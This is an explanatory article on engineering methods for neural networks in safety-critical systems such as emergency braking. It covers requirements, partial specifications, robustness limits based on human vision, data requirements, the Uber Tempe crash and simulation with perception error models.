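# Software engineering tools for neural networks in safety-relevant systems

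## Why a trained component breaks the usual engineering process

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment, such as flight controls, anti-lock brakes or a radiation therapy machine. For decades, engineers wrote the software in these systems as instructions that other engineers could read. Since deep neural networks began to outperform other methods at image recognition in 2012, manufacturers have been adding them to cars, aircraft and medical devices. They use them mostly for tasks that nobody has managed to reduce to explicit rules that work well, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image. A *trained component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from a neural network fitted to data instead of from written code.

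Software engineering tools for trained components help engineers write requirements for the components, inspect and test them, monitor them in operation, and argue that they are safe enough to use. Tools for most of these tasks already exist for ordinary software, but they work poorly for trained components because they were designed for a process that assumes written requirements, readable code and tests that trace back to both.

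### The conventional chain from hazard to test

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives a sequence for functional safety work. Engineers first list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, choose safeguards, and turn the safeguards into written safety requirements. They design and build the system only after writing these requirements, then check it against them and monitor it in service.

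In automatic emergency braking, for example, one hazard is that the car fails to brake for a person in the road. Another is that it brakes hard for no reason on a motorway with a lorry close behind. To address the first hazard, a requirement might specify how soon the brakes must act once an obstacle is within a given distance. Designers assign that requirement to particular software modules, which programmers then write.

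Engineers draw this process as a letter V and call it the V-model. The left arm descends from system requirements through software requirements and module design to the code at the bottom. The right arm rises through tests of single modules, tests of modules working together, and tests of the whole system. Each level of testing checks the software against the document at the same height on the left arm. Every test references the requirement it checks, so an auditor can trace any requirement to its code and tests. Starting this carefully makes economic sense because, according to the National Academies committee, an error found late costs far more to fix than one found during requirements analysis.

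Traceability shows that each requirement has a test, but not that the tests exercise all the code, so engineers also measure *structural coverage*. Suppose a module contains the rule "if speed exceeds 10 and distance is below 20, brake". Statement coverage requires every instruction to run at least once, which a single test that triggers braking achieves. Branch coverage adds a test in which the car does not brake. Modified condition/decision coverage requires tests showing that speed alone can change the outcome and that distance alone can too, which takes three tests here. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) explains that the level of coverage engineers must reach depends on how much safety rests on the module. If no test reaches a line, either nobody needs the line or somebody forgot to write down the requirement behind it.

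This way of working has a good record. The committee cites a 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Carefully developed software is only part of the reason.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula, arranged in layers of small units that engineers call neurons. Each neuron takes numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function. With one widespread choice of function, the rectified linear unit, the result is

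a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The number a is the neuron's *activation* for that input. In an image classifier, the first layer receives each pixel's brightness, and the last layer produces one score for each class, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". The class with the highest score is the classifier's prediction.

Training sets the weights. In supervised learning, the usual kind for perception, developers collect examples and attach the right answer, or *label*, to each. The weights start random. A training algorithm runs examples through the network, computes a *loss* (a single number that grows with the errors) and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times. Large vision networks have millions or billions of weights, and the loss rarely reaches zero even on the training examples. Reinforcement learning is often used instead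 to train networks that control a machine. The algorithm tries actions and adjusts the weights according to the rewards that follow.

The examples that shape the weights are the *training data*. Developers hold back other examples, the *test data*, to estimate how well the finished network will do on inputs it has never processed. Mohseni and colleagues write the probability of a wrong answer as R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], where h is the network, x is an input with true label y, and x and y come from some distribution D. Nobody knows D, so developers estimate R(h) as the share of wrong answers on the test data.

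The estimate is accurate to the extent that the test data resemble the inputs in real use. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, point out that ordinary practice does little to ensure this. Developers usually collect one dataset and split it into training and test sets. The two sets therefore resemble each other closely, but developers are only assuming that they also resemble the data in operation.

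### Where the chain breaks

The usual process first breaks down at requirements. A conventional module has a written functional specification, but a trained component has a set of examples instead, because nobody knows how to state in terms of pixels that an image contains a car. Even everyday descriptions are imprecise. Pedestrians differ in age and in whether they carry bags or umbrellas, and Kuwajima and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot define the function "detect pedestrians" without ambiguity. Examples also leave gaps, because no one can collect every camera image in combination with every reading from the other sensors. Developers therefore rely on an input between two training examples getting an answer between their labels, a condition that is hard to satisfy for some learning algorithms. Researchers have proposed partial specifications, which state only some properties of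 a right answer, to recover at least part of the missing specification.

Engineers can still specify the *operational design domain*, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds, light) in which a system is meant to function. For a driver-assistance system, these might be motorways in daylight and good weather. Enforcing the domain is harder than specifying it, because the car has to detect when it has left the domain. If it uses a camera and a second network to recognise fog, that detector also makes mistakes.

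The next step is the review of design and code. A reviewer can see that a braking rule says 200 where the requirement is 20, but a single weight in a network corresponds to no requirement, so no reviewer could call it wrong. The National Academies committee considers it impossible at present to inspect the internals of a large network for errors or for gaps in what it has learned. Changes are also harder to contain. A programmer can repair one function without altering the others, but retraining a network to fix one weakness can change every weight, a problem known in the field as "change anything, change everything". Redundancy is harder to establish too, because two networks with similar weaknesses do not back each other up, and without a design specification engineers have trouble finding out whether the weaknesses are similar.

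Structural coverage fails in an odder way, by becoming too easy. The code that runs a typical image classifier consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and it is the same code for every image. A few inputs, sometimes a single one, will execute every line. A perfect coverage score then carries almost no information about whether the network can find a pedestrian at dusk. (Some researchers have counted neurons instead of lines, under the name neuron coverage.)

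Mathematical proof could in principle do what coverage cannot, and for small networks it sometimes does. But exact verification of a network is NP-hard, as Mohseni and colleagues note, so in practice the effort can increase steeply as the network grows. The National Academies committee judged in 2025 that verification methods were still orders of magnitude behind the perception networks in use. The test problems for those methods came from collections of very small images. Since verification does not yet scale to the networks in use, testing is the remaining option.

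Every test needs a *test oracle*, a rule that decides whether the output is right. For ordinary software, the oracle comes from the requirement. For a trained component, it is usually a label that a person attached by hand, so someone has to label each new test image, and people misplace boxes or overlook objects. Engineers can also make new tests by altering old ones, but the old label may not carry over. A street scene keeps its label if they add a little fog, but the right answer becomes unclear once the fog is so thick that no human could find the pedestrian either.

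When developers report only overall accuracy, they can also hide failures on rare cases. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images contains 50 of pedestrians at night. A network that misses all 50 and gets everything else right has an accuracy of 99.5 per cent. Training tends to produce such results, because an algorithm that minimises average loss gives up accuracy on rare cases to improve on common ones. Kuwajima and colleagues propose that developers treat the test data as the requirement and the training data as part of the design. In their example, the specification fixes the share of test data from each condition (40 per cent fine days, 30 per cent fine nights, 20 per cent rainy days, 10 per cent rainy nights) and sets separate targets for each. On a fine day, for instance, the network must recognise 90 per cent of pedestrians and 80 per cent of vehicles. Those targets are far too low for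 a real car, but setting them separately is useful because good results in other conditions can no longer mask poor results at night.

A good test result can go out of date because a network's error rate can rise even when its weights stay the same. This can happen under *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the data the network receives in use. The training data may not cover parts of the operational design domain, or it may come from simulated scenes that differ from real ones. The mix of cases can also change, so that once-rare cases become common. The National Academies committee gives the example of a medical imaging system trained on data from patients at a university hospital and then used at one that treats mainly military veterans or people from rural areas.

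### What the National Academies committee found

The committee starts from the observation that trained components make mistakes at rates safety engineers are not used to. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, an error rate of 5 per cent is considered excellent, while validation techniques for conventional critical software aim for failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The comparison is rough, because benchmark errors are counted per image and safety engineers normally count failures per hour of operation. A car that misses a pedestrian in one frame may also detect them in the next, although successive frames share the same fog and glare, so errors probably come in runs. The committee regards the gap as essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone, and correcting for the difference in units seems unlikely to change that conclusion. It concludes that the rest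 of the system has to allow for errors and hedge against them, for example by slowing down and moving closer when the object ahead is unclear.

Accuracy figures don't reveal the causes of some errors. A network meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as important evidence for a bear. This is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that holds in the data for reasons unrelated to the task. Test images from the same source will contain the same snow, so the network will pass. The committee therefore wants engineers to test for such shortcuts directly, by changing backgrounds and by examining which regions of an image are responsible for the output. It found that the methods for both still need work.

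Its most awkward finding is that engineers cannot check some assumptions before deployment. The committee calls public roads an open world, meaning that new kinds of object turn up even inside the operational design domain. A safe system therefore needs to detect novel objects. But a network learns to represent only the features its training task requires, so the detector may well miss a new object that differs from familiar ones only in a respect that never varied in the training data. Engineers can hold back some unusual objects from training and measure how many the detector catches, but that figure is valid only if those objects are representative of the new ones the car will meet. The detector that decides whether the car is still inside its domain has the same problem.

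The committee proposes dividing the operational design domain into a catalogue of scenarios and engineering the data so that the component reaches a required accuracy in each. A separate team would write its own data requirements and collect its own verification data. This addresses the problem of averages fairly directly. It does much less for scenarios that neither team thought of, for which the committee relies on a permanent loop of detecting novelties, collecting data on them and retraining.

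### Earlier surveys of the gap

Kuwajima and colleagues at the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO had gone through the chain in this way before the committee did. They described trained components by four things they lack: a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability, and robustness (small changes to an input can change the output drastically). They then checked whether each lack would prevent proper measurement of each of the 366 basic quantities in SQuARE, an international standard for software quality. Of the 1,464 combinations, they marked 20 as affected, including eight because of missing requirements and seven because of poor robustness.

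The problem looks more serious than 20 out of 1,464 suggests, because the affected quantities include functional correctness, mean time between failures and the number of redundant components. The standard measures functional correctness as 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B the number of functions considered. Engineers cannot determine A for a trained component, because a slight change in the input may turn a correct result into an incorrect one. They cannot determine B either, because nobody can say how many functions "detect pedestrians" amounts to. The count of 20 deserves some caution, since it rests on the judgement of the three engineers. They marked none of the 22 security quantities as affected, although the same paper describes how invisible noise in an image can mislead a network and threaten an automated car.

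Much of the usual engineering process still applies to trained components. Mohseni and colleagues cite an analysis of automotive software safety by Salay and others, which found that about 40 per cent of the methods do not apply to machine learning models.

Researchers had meanwhile been working on replacements, though unevenly. *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues, 2021) sorted 248 papers published between January 2010 and March 2020 by the engineering activities they addressed, and a paper could count under several.

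| Activity | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing | 115 |
| Quality | 59 |
| Models and methods (including formal verification) | 38 |
| Design | 34 |
| Process | 31 |
| Construction | 23 |
| Requirements | 17 |
| Maintenance | 6 |
| Other areas | 4 |

Forty of the testing papers offered automatic ways to generate test cases. Only 17 papers in the whole collection dealt with requirements, and just one of those covered the whole requirements process. Researchers had therefore done far more work on generating tests than on what a test should check, even though the papers listed the lack of reliable oracles as an open problem. The evidence for the tools was also often thin, and about 65 per cent of the empirical studies did not discuss any threats to the validity of their results. These counts stop in early 2020, when the field was growing fast (4 papers in 2015, 102 in 2019).

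Five years later, the National Academies committee's list of research gaps still included better tools for specifying data requirements, scalable ways to explain a network's outputs, and verification that works on large networks. In practice, an engineer who builds or assesses a trained component needs three things. The first is a way to see what the network does, including what it relies on when it gets the answer right. The second is a model of what the network should do, to compare with what it does. This model may cover only part of the behaviour, but it must be precise enough for a computer to check. The third is a way to generate tests that show where the network and the model differ, since they will agree on most ordinary inputs.

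## Writing requirements for a trained component

Engineers can specify much of what a pedestrian detector must do, even though nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. They start from a hazard of the whole system and work out what the trained component must do to help avoid it. They then specify as much of that behaviour as they can and write requirements for the data to cover the rest. The example in this section is an emergency brake that uses a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians.

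### From the hazard to the component

The hazard is that the car fails to brake for a person in the road. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that engineers can specify the whole system precisely even when they cannot specify the network inside it. Their requirement for an emergency brake uses temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time:

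G [car moving ⇒ dist(car, obstacle) > Δ]

G means "at all times", so the car must keep more than a distance Δ from every obstacle while it is moving. The requirement is written in terms of distance and motion, which engineers can measure, rather than pixels.

Developers cannot train a network on that requirement directly, so someone has to derive a requirement for the component from it. Under ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, engineers grade each hazard by risk from A (lowest) to D (highest). Every requirement derived from the hazard inherits its grade, and higher grades require more rigorous development. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reviews the standard's software requirements and adapts those that do not fit trained components.

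A first attempt at a requirement for the brake might be, "If a pedestrian is in the car's path and within d metres, the component shall report a pedestrian with probability at least p." The distance d depends on the car's speed and brakes, and engineers can find it by simulation. The probability p depends on how many misses the rest of the system can make up for. A second requirement has to limit false alarms.

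Salay and Czarnecki add a step here to check whether the job needs a network at all. If engineers can specify a safety requirement completely, they should program it. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" fails this test, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" passes, because radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and ordinary signal processing can do it. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a brake that meets the second requirement also meets the first, though it will probably stop for some harmless objects too. The substitution fails only when the car must distinguish a person from other obstacles, for instance when it cannot avoid hitting one of two.

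If the network stays, p has to become a target for single images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for a sign detector that confirms a sign only after enough hits in a series of images. Suppose the detector needs at least x hits in n images and has a probability h of a hit in each. If errors in different images were independent, the probability of confirming would be

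P = Σ C(n, k) hᵏ (1 − h)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from x to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of n. With h = 0.9 and three hits needed out of five, P is about 99.1 per cent. But errors in successive images tend to come in runs. If the detector always hit or missed all five together, P would be only 90 per cent, and misses would be more than ten times as common. An engineer who assumes independence can therefore set the per-image target much too low.

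### The strongest partial specification

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of ISO 26262 depends on having a specification. They judged which of the standard's recommended methods would still apply without one, and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply, even if people can understand how the component works. With a specification, 97 per cent of the testing methods still apply even if people can't understand the component, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods do.

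The adapted rule replaces the complete specification with a *partial specification* and a set of requirements for the data. The partial specification should be the strongest engineers can write, so that it leaves as little as possible to learning. It is a constraint that every input and its output must satisfy, and engineers can write it as a precondition and a postcondition. For every input I that satisfies the precondition, the pair of I and the network's output F(I) must satisfy the postcondition. A partial specification may permit several outputs for such an input, whereas a complete specification would permit exactly one.

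For a yes-or-no detector, engineers can look for sufficient and necessary conditions. Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition for a pedestrian is an upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. It leaves out a person in a wheelchair, who is still a pedestrian. Their necessary condition is a height below 8 feet. They claim only that both conditions hold with high likelihood. A shop-window mannequin meets the first, and an adult with a child on their shoulders may fail the second. Exceptions to the necessary condition are more dangerous here because they rule out a real person, while exceptions to the sufficient condition cause needless braking.

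Engineers can also use knowledge about context (a figure inside a shop window is probably a mannequin) or statistics such as the distribution of pedestrians' heights. They can use the height distribution to tell that a whole dataset is unusual, but not that any single output is wrong. They can build a partial specification into the training loss, use it to generate new examples, or check outputs against it while the car is driving.

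All this is subject to what Salay and Czarnecki call the *grounding problem*. Their sufficient condition defines "pedestrian" in terms of legs, arms and heads, and nobody can specify those in pixels either. One option is to use a partly trained model of body parts that people can still inspect. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes another, a *specification network*, a second network trained to recognise the thing named in the requirement. The requirement for the brake then becomes "if the second network reports a pedestrian, the first shall too", which a computer can check. The paper suggests that regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV might supply these networks as references.

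The check can miss a violation when both networks overlook the same person, because the precondition is then false and the requirement counts as satisfied. Testing before deployment is simpler, since a label or a simulator can supply the pedestrian's position without a second network.

### Choosing the kind of requirement

Seshia and colleagues classify the properties that researchers have specified for neural networks. Two classes, input-output relations and robustness, matter most for the brake. The brake also needs requirements for performance in each scenario and for calibrated uncertainty, because no detector will be right every time.

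An *input-output relation* has the form P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y), where P is the precondition on the input x and Q is the postcondition on the output y. For example, if a pedestrian stands in the road within d metres, the output shall contain a box around them. This form suits any case where engineers can check the precondition and know the right answer. It also makes it easier to turn requirements into tests.

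*Robustness* requires the output to stay the same under stated changes to the input, so it's useful when the images are unlabelled. The local form requires f(x + δ) to give the same class as f(x) for every change δ below some size. The global form requires this around every input x. Seshia and colleagues warn that robustness to small pixel changes is not enough, because some misclassifications affect the car far more than others. They prefer to compare scenes, requiring similar arrangements of cars and people to produce similar outputs.

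Larger changes to an input can also leave the correct answer unchanged. A pedestrian moved to another part of the image is still a pedestrian, a property that Seshia and colleagues class as *semantic invariance*. Engineers need to be careful about which output they apply this property to, because moving the person from the pavement into the road should change the braking decision but not the label. A detector that never reports a pedestrian is perfectly robust, so a robustness requirement is useful only alongside a requirement for correct answers.

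*Performance per scenario* replaces "always" with a rate, because some missed pedestrians are certain and a single one would violate a universal requirement. AMLAS, a six-stage guide to building a safety case for machine learning in autonomous systems, separates performance requirements from robustness requirements, which state the conditions under which the performance must hold. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) proposes giving each performance requirement its own range of conditions, including camera noise. For the brake, engineers would set a separate p for, say, rain at night with a stated amount of noise. The National Academies committee adds that scenarios with worse consequences should have much lower error rates, and that developers can train for this by penalizing errors in those scenarios more heavily.

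*Calibrated uncertainty* requires a network's confidence to match how often its outputs are correct. If the component gives a probability of 0.99 that a pedestrian will end up in one of several places, the pedestrian must do so 99 per cent of the time. This is worth requiring when the rest of the car can respond to uncertainty, for example by slowing down. It cannot replace a performance requirement. If 2 per cent of images contain a pedestrian, a detector that outputs "2 per cent" for every image is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish images with pedestrians from those without. A network can also be calibrated across all conditions combined but overconfident at night, so engineers have reason to require calibration in each scenario too.

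Most of the other classes matter less for this brake. *Monotonicity*, for instance, is more relevant to a network that approves loans, where a higher income, all else equal, should never turn an approval into a refusal.

### Taking the limits from human performance

A robustness requirement needs a limit on how much image degradation the network must tolerate, because enough frost on a lens will hide a person completely. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) bases this limit on human performance. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either.

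Hu and colleagues first needed a measure of how much an image has changed to the human eye. They used VIF, an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when an altered image is as good as the original and falls towards 0 as it degrades. They defined the visual change as Δᵥ = 1 − VIF, and set it to 0 for changes that are invisible or improve the image. The settings of an image filter are a poor guide to visual change because the same brightening can reveal an object in a dark picture and wash it out in a bright one.

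To choose realistic changes, they went through a checklist of 1,470 ways computer vision can go wrong and kept the 954 that a change to a single image could represent. Of 50 common image transformations, 45 matched something on the list. They tested eight, including frost, defocus blur, brightness and noise.

About 2,000 people took part online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants then said whether it showed a car. For each transformation, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs and collected five answers per image, for a total of 80,000 answers for the main image collection. They sorted the pairs by visual change (Δᵥ) and used a statistical test to find where people's performance dropped significantly. With frost, accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.84, and answers stayed consistent with those for the originals up to 0.91.

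Each limit gives a requirement that a computer can check. *Correctness-preservation* requires the network to be at least as accurate on images with frost up to 0.84 as on the originals. *Prediction-preservation* requires its answers to stay as consistent with frost up to 0.91 as they are under the smallest changes. The second requirement needs no labels because it compares the network's answers only with each other.

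None of the 13 pre-trained networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. However, the requirements allow no drop, and in the main image collection the networks' accuracy typically fell by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. In a second collection of very small images, it fell by up to 8 points. The comparison with existing benchmarks may be more useful. One network came second of seven on a standard benchmark for JPEG compression but last on prediction-preservation, so it was fairly accurate on altered images but changed its answers more than the others did. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later extended the approach to 14 kinds of image corruption and found a larger gap between networks and people than earlier work had.

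An engineer could not copy these limits into the requirements for the brake. They apply to recognising cars in one collection of photographs, and in the collection of small images the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. Setting limits for pedestrians and a particular camera would require a new experiment. The requirements are also relative, so engineers still need an absolute target. In Hu and colleagues' worked example, a network that classifies one image in three correctly both before and after the change satisfies correctness-preservation. The method also sets no requirements for conditions where people fail, although a driver needs an emergency brake most in those conditions.

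### Requirements for the data

The network has to learn from examples whatever the partial specification leaves open. Salay and Czarnecki want the data to cover the whole range of possible inputs, with more examples where an error would be more dangerous. They borrow a method from ordinary software testing, in which engineers divide the inputs by several characteristics, then sample different combinations and the boundaries.

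The National Academies committee calls these characteristics dimensions of variability. For the brake, they would include distance, light, weather, the person's age, clothing and posture, how much of the person is hidden, and what the person carries or pushes. Eight dimensions with four values each give 65,536 combinations, so engineers cannot cover them all and have to choose which ones to cover based on risk.

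If some of the dimensions are stated as measurable properties of the image, a program can check an entire dataset against them. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) states such properties for a system that locates intruders. Objects must cover between 20 and 400 square pixels, with 95 per cent of them between 20 and 100, their positions must be spread evenly over the image, and the mean brightness must lie in a fixed range. These checks would not reveal that a dataset contains nobody in a wheelchair, so people who know what occurs on the road are still needed to draw up the list of dimensions.

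The committee recommends using a *learning curve* to estimate how much data is needed. Developers collect some exploratory data, train the network on growing portions of it, and plot accuracy against the number of examples. The curve often follows a regular pattern, which they can extrapolate to larger datasets. Suppose the error rate is 8 per cent with 10,000 images and 4 per cent with 100,000. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase, reaching 1 per cent will take 10 million images. At that point, adding a radar may be cheaper than collecting more images, and the committee treats the accuracy target as this kind of trade-off. The estimate assumes that the pattern continues. A curve for all images together is also a poor guide to accuracy on pedestrians at night, so each scenario needs its own curve.

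If 1 per cent of the test labels are wrong, a perfect network will appear to have an error rate of 1 per cent, and the test cannot confirm a lower rate, however much data it contains. The committee therefore wants designers to estimate the labelling error rate during the exploratory stage. According to Hu and colleagues, at least three people typically label each training image independently. This catches slips, but three people following the same vague instructions can make the same mistake. The instructions have to specify, for example, whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. A separate verification team that collects its own data and writes its own instructions is more likely to notice such problems.

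### Omitted requirements and the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour.

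The system never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her first as a vehicle and then as "other", switched between the two several times, and changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact. The label went back to "other" about 1.5 seconds before impact and to "bicycle" again at 1.2 seconds. Every time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and based the new prediction on the typical goal of the new class. It expected vehicles and bicycles to continue along their lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary because they had no goal. None of the predictions up to 2.5 seconds before impact put her in the car's path, although she was walking towards it the whole time.

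The system also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. In reporting this, Smart Cities Dive wrote that the car "wasn't programed to react to jaywalkers", a stronger claim than the NTSB made. The investigators said the system might have used the woman's speed to predict that she would cross if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

According to the same news report, the system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Other design decisions limited its response. To guard against false alarms, the software suppressed braking for one second after detecting an emergency. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software would only slow the car gradually and alert the operator. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate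 risk assessment among the contributing factors.

The wrong labels were errors of a kind any perception network makes. They became so dangerous because the design did not require the system to keep an object's predicted path when its label changed, or to handle a person crossing mid-block. A more accurate network would have made the crash less likely, but the design would still have lacked both requirements. Uber restricted testing by speed, road type and weather but not by darkness, so a person crossing at night was within the operational design domain. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the severity of the impact. Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

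The first attempt at a requirement for the emergency brake has a similar gap. It applies only when a pedestrian is "in the car's path", and the woman in Tempe was outside it for most of those 5.6 seconds. Adding "or moving towards it" closes the gap, but the component must then track people over time, which adds requirements for its data. Testing against the original wording would not have exposed the problem, because the precondition would have been false. The National Academies committee suggests that several teams write the requirements independently and compare the results. Agreement between them is encouraging, but they may all have missed the same case.

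## Simulating requirements before the network exists

Engineers can test the requirements for a neural network before it exists. They write each requirement as a formula and simulate the car with a simple program in place of the network. A computer then checks whether each simulated run satisfies the formula. Because the engineers choose how often the stand-in makes errors, they can find out how many errors it can make before the car fails to meet the requirements, and use that as a target for the real network. They can also find mistakes in the requirements while these are still easy to correct.

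### Writing a requirement as a formula

The requirement for the emergency brake in the previous section used G, "at all times". For a simulation, engineers usually need a notation with numbers and deadlines, such as *signal temporal logic*. A signal is a quantity that changes over time, like the car's speed v or its distance d from a pedestrian. The simplest formulas compare a signal with a number, as in d > 2. Engineers combine these comparisons with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written ⇒), and add two operators for time:

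- G[a,b] A means that A is true at every moment between a and b seconds from now ("always").
- F[a,b] A means that A is true at one or more moments between a and b seconds from now ("eventually").

One operator can go inside another. The formula

G[0,60] (d < 20 ⇒ F[0,0.5] braking)

means that throughout the first minute, whenever a pedestrian is less than 20 metres away, the car brakes within half a second. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, define "always" through "eventually": G A is the same as "not F not A". A car always keeps its distance if there is no moment at which it fails to.

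### Computing the requirement margin

A car that stops 5 centimetres from a pedestrian gets the same yes-or-no verdict as one that stops 5 metres away. The *requirement margin* distinguishes them. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size shows by how much. Temporal logic researchers call this margin robustness, but it is unrelated to a network's robustness to altered images.

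A computer calculates the margin of a formula from the margins of its parts. *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (2018) gives the rules for comparisons and "eventually", and the other rules are equally standard.

| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| not A | the margin of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
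| G[a,b] A | the smallest margin of A between a and b |
| F[a,b] A | the largest margin of A between a and b |

"Always" takes the minimum because one bad moment violates it, while "eventually" takes the maximum because one good moment satisfies it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian comes into view 30 metres ahead. The brakes take effect one second later and slow the car by 8 m/s every second.

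| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d (m) | 30.0 | 23.1 | 16.1 | 10.2 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Speed v (m/s) | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 0 |

For G[0,3] (d > 2), the computer subtracts 2 from each distance and takes the smallest result, which is 4.1 − 2 = 2.1, so the car satisfies the requirement with 2.1 metres to spare. For F[0,3] (v < 1), it subtracts each speed from 1 and takes the largest result, which is 1 − 0 = 1. If the deadline were 2.5 seconds, the largest result would be 1 − 1.9 = −0.9, and the car would violate the requirement.

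Joining the two three-second requirements with "and" gives a margin of 1, the smaller of 2.1 and 1. But the 2.1 is in metres and the 1 is in metres per second. If the engineers had measured distance in kilometres, the margin would be 0.0021. The sign of the margin doesn't depend on the units, but its size means little unless engineers first scale the signals to comparable ranges.

### Finding how good the network must be

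A *perception error model* is a program that takes the place of the sensors and the network in a simulation. The simulator has a list of every object and its true position. The model deletes some objects from the list, moves others, and passes the result to the software that decides when to brake. It doesn't produce images, so it needs far less computing power than a simulated camera. Engineers can raise its error rates until the car no longer meets its requirements.

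For a simple case, engineers can calculate by hand how long the network has to detect a pedestrian. The figures here are illustrative. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, it travels 4.2 metres before slowing down. Braking at 8 m/s² takes another v²/(2 × 8) = 12.1 metres, so the car needs about 16 metres to stop. If the pedestrian becomes visible at 30 metres, the network has about 14 metres, or just under one second, to detect them. At 10 frames a second, that is about nine frames.

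Suppose the network misses the pedestrian in 30 per cent of frames, and one detection is enough to trigger the brakes. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in all nine frames is 0.3⁹, or about 2 in 100,000. If the misses always occur together, because the pedestrian is wearing dark clothes or standing in glare, the probability is still 30 per cent. To keep the probability below one in a million, the network could miss 21 per cent of frames if the misses are independent, but fewer than one in a million if they always occur together.

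Real networks fall somewhere in between. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) represents this with a Markov chain, in which the probability of missing an object depends on whether the model missed it in the previous step. If q is the probability that one miss follows another, the probability of missing all nine frames is 0.3 × q⁸. This is 0.5 per cent for q = 0.6 and 13 per cent for q = 0.9, although the overall miss rate is 30 per cent in both cases. A requirement for the brake therefore needs to limit how long misses last as well as how often they happen.

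The design of the braking software also affects the failure rate. If the software waits for three detections before braking, to avoid false alarms, it will get fewer than three in nine frames about 0.4 per cent of the time, even if misses are independent. That is roughly 200 times the failure rate if it braked after a single detection.

### An experiment with three sets of sensors

To fit their error models, Piazzoni and colleagues ran the perception software from Apollo, an open-source driving system, on 1,000 recorded 20-second scenes and compared its output with the objects' labelled positions. They divided the car's surroundings into zones by distance and direction, and grouped the objects by how much of them was visible. They gave each combination of zone and visibility its own probabilities of missing an object and its own typical position errors. They built one model for a camera alone,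 one for lidar alone, and one for camera, lidar and radar together.

They then put each model into a simulator with Apollo's driving software and ran three scenarios 500 times each. They counted a run as unsafe if the car came within a metre of the obstacle.

| Scenario | Camera alone | Lidar alone | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% unsafe | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 61.6% unsafe | 0% | 0% |
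| Both | 59.0% unsafe | 0% | 0% |

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others. It failed because it reported the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the driving software did not predict a collision. A requirement for the detection rate alone would not have revealed this. The car was safer with the camera model when the scenarios were combined, because it drove more slowly with two obstacles around.

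Even with no unsafe runs in 500, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which would be far too high for an emergency brake.

The results also depend on whether the error model is realistic. Piazzoni and colleagues consider a model valid only if the car behaves similarly with the model and with the perception system it replaces. Checking this for a model fitted to real data would require physical tests, so they suggest comparing the size and distribution of the errors, which is easier but probably less effective. Their own model never produces false detections, so it cannot be used to test a requirement that limits false alarms. The data they used was also labelled only twice a second, which is too seldom to measure how misses cluster over nine frames at 10 frames a second.

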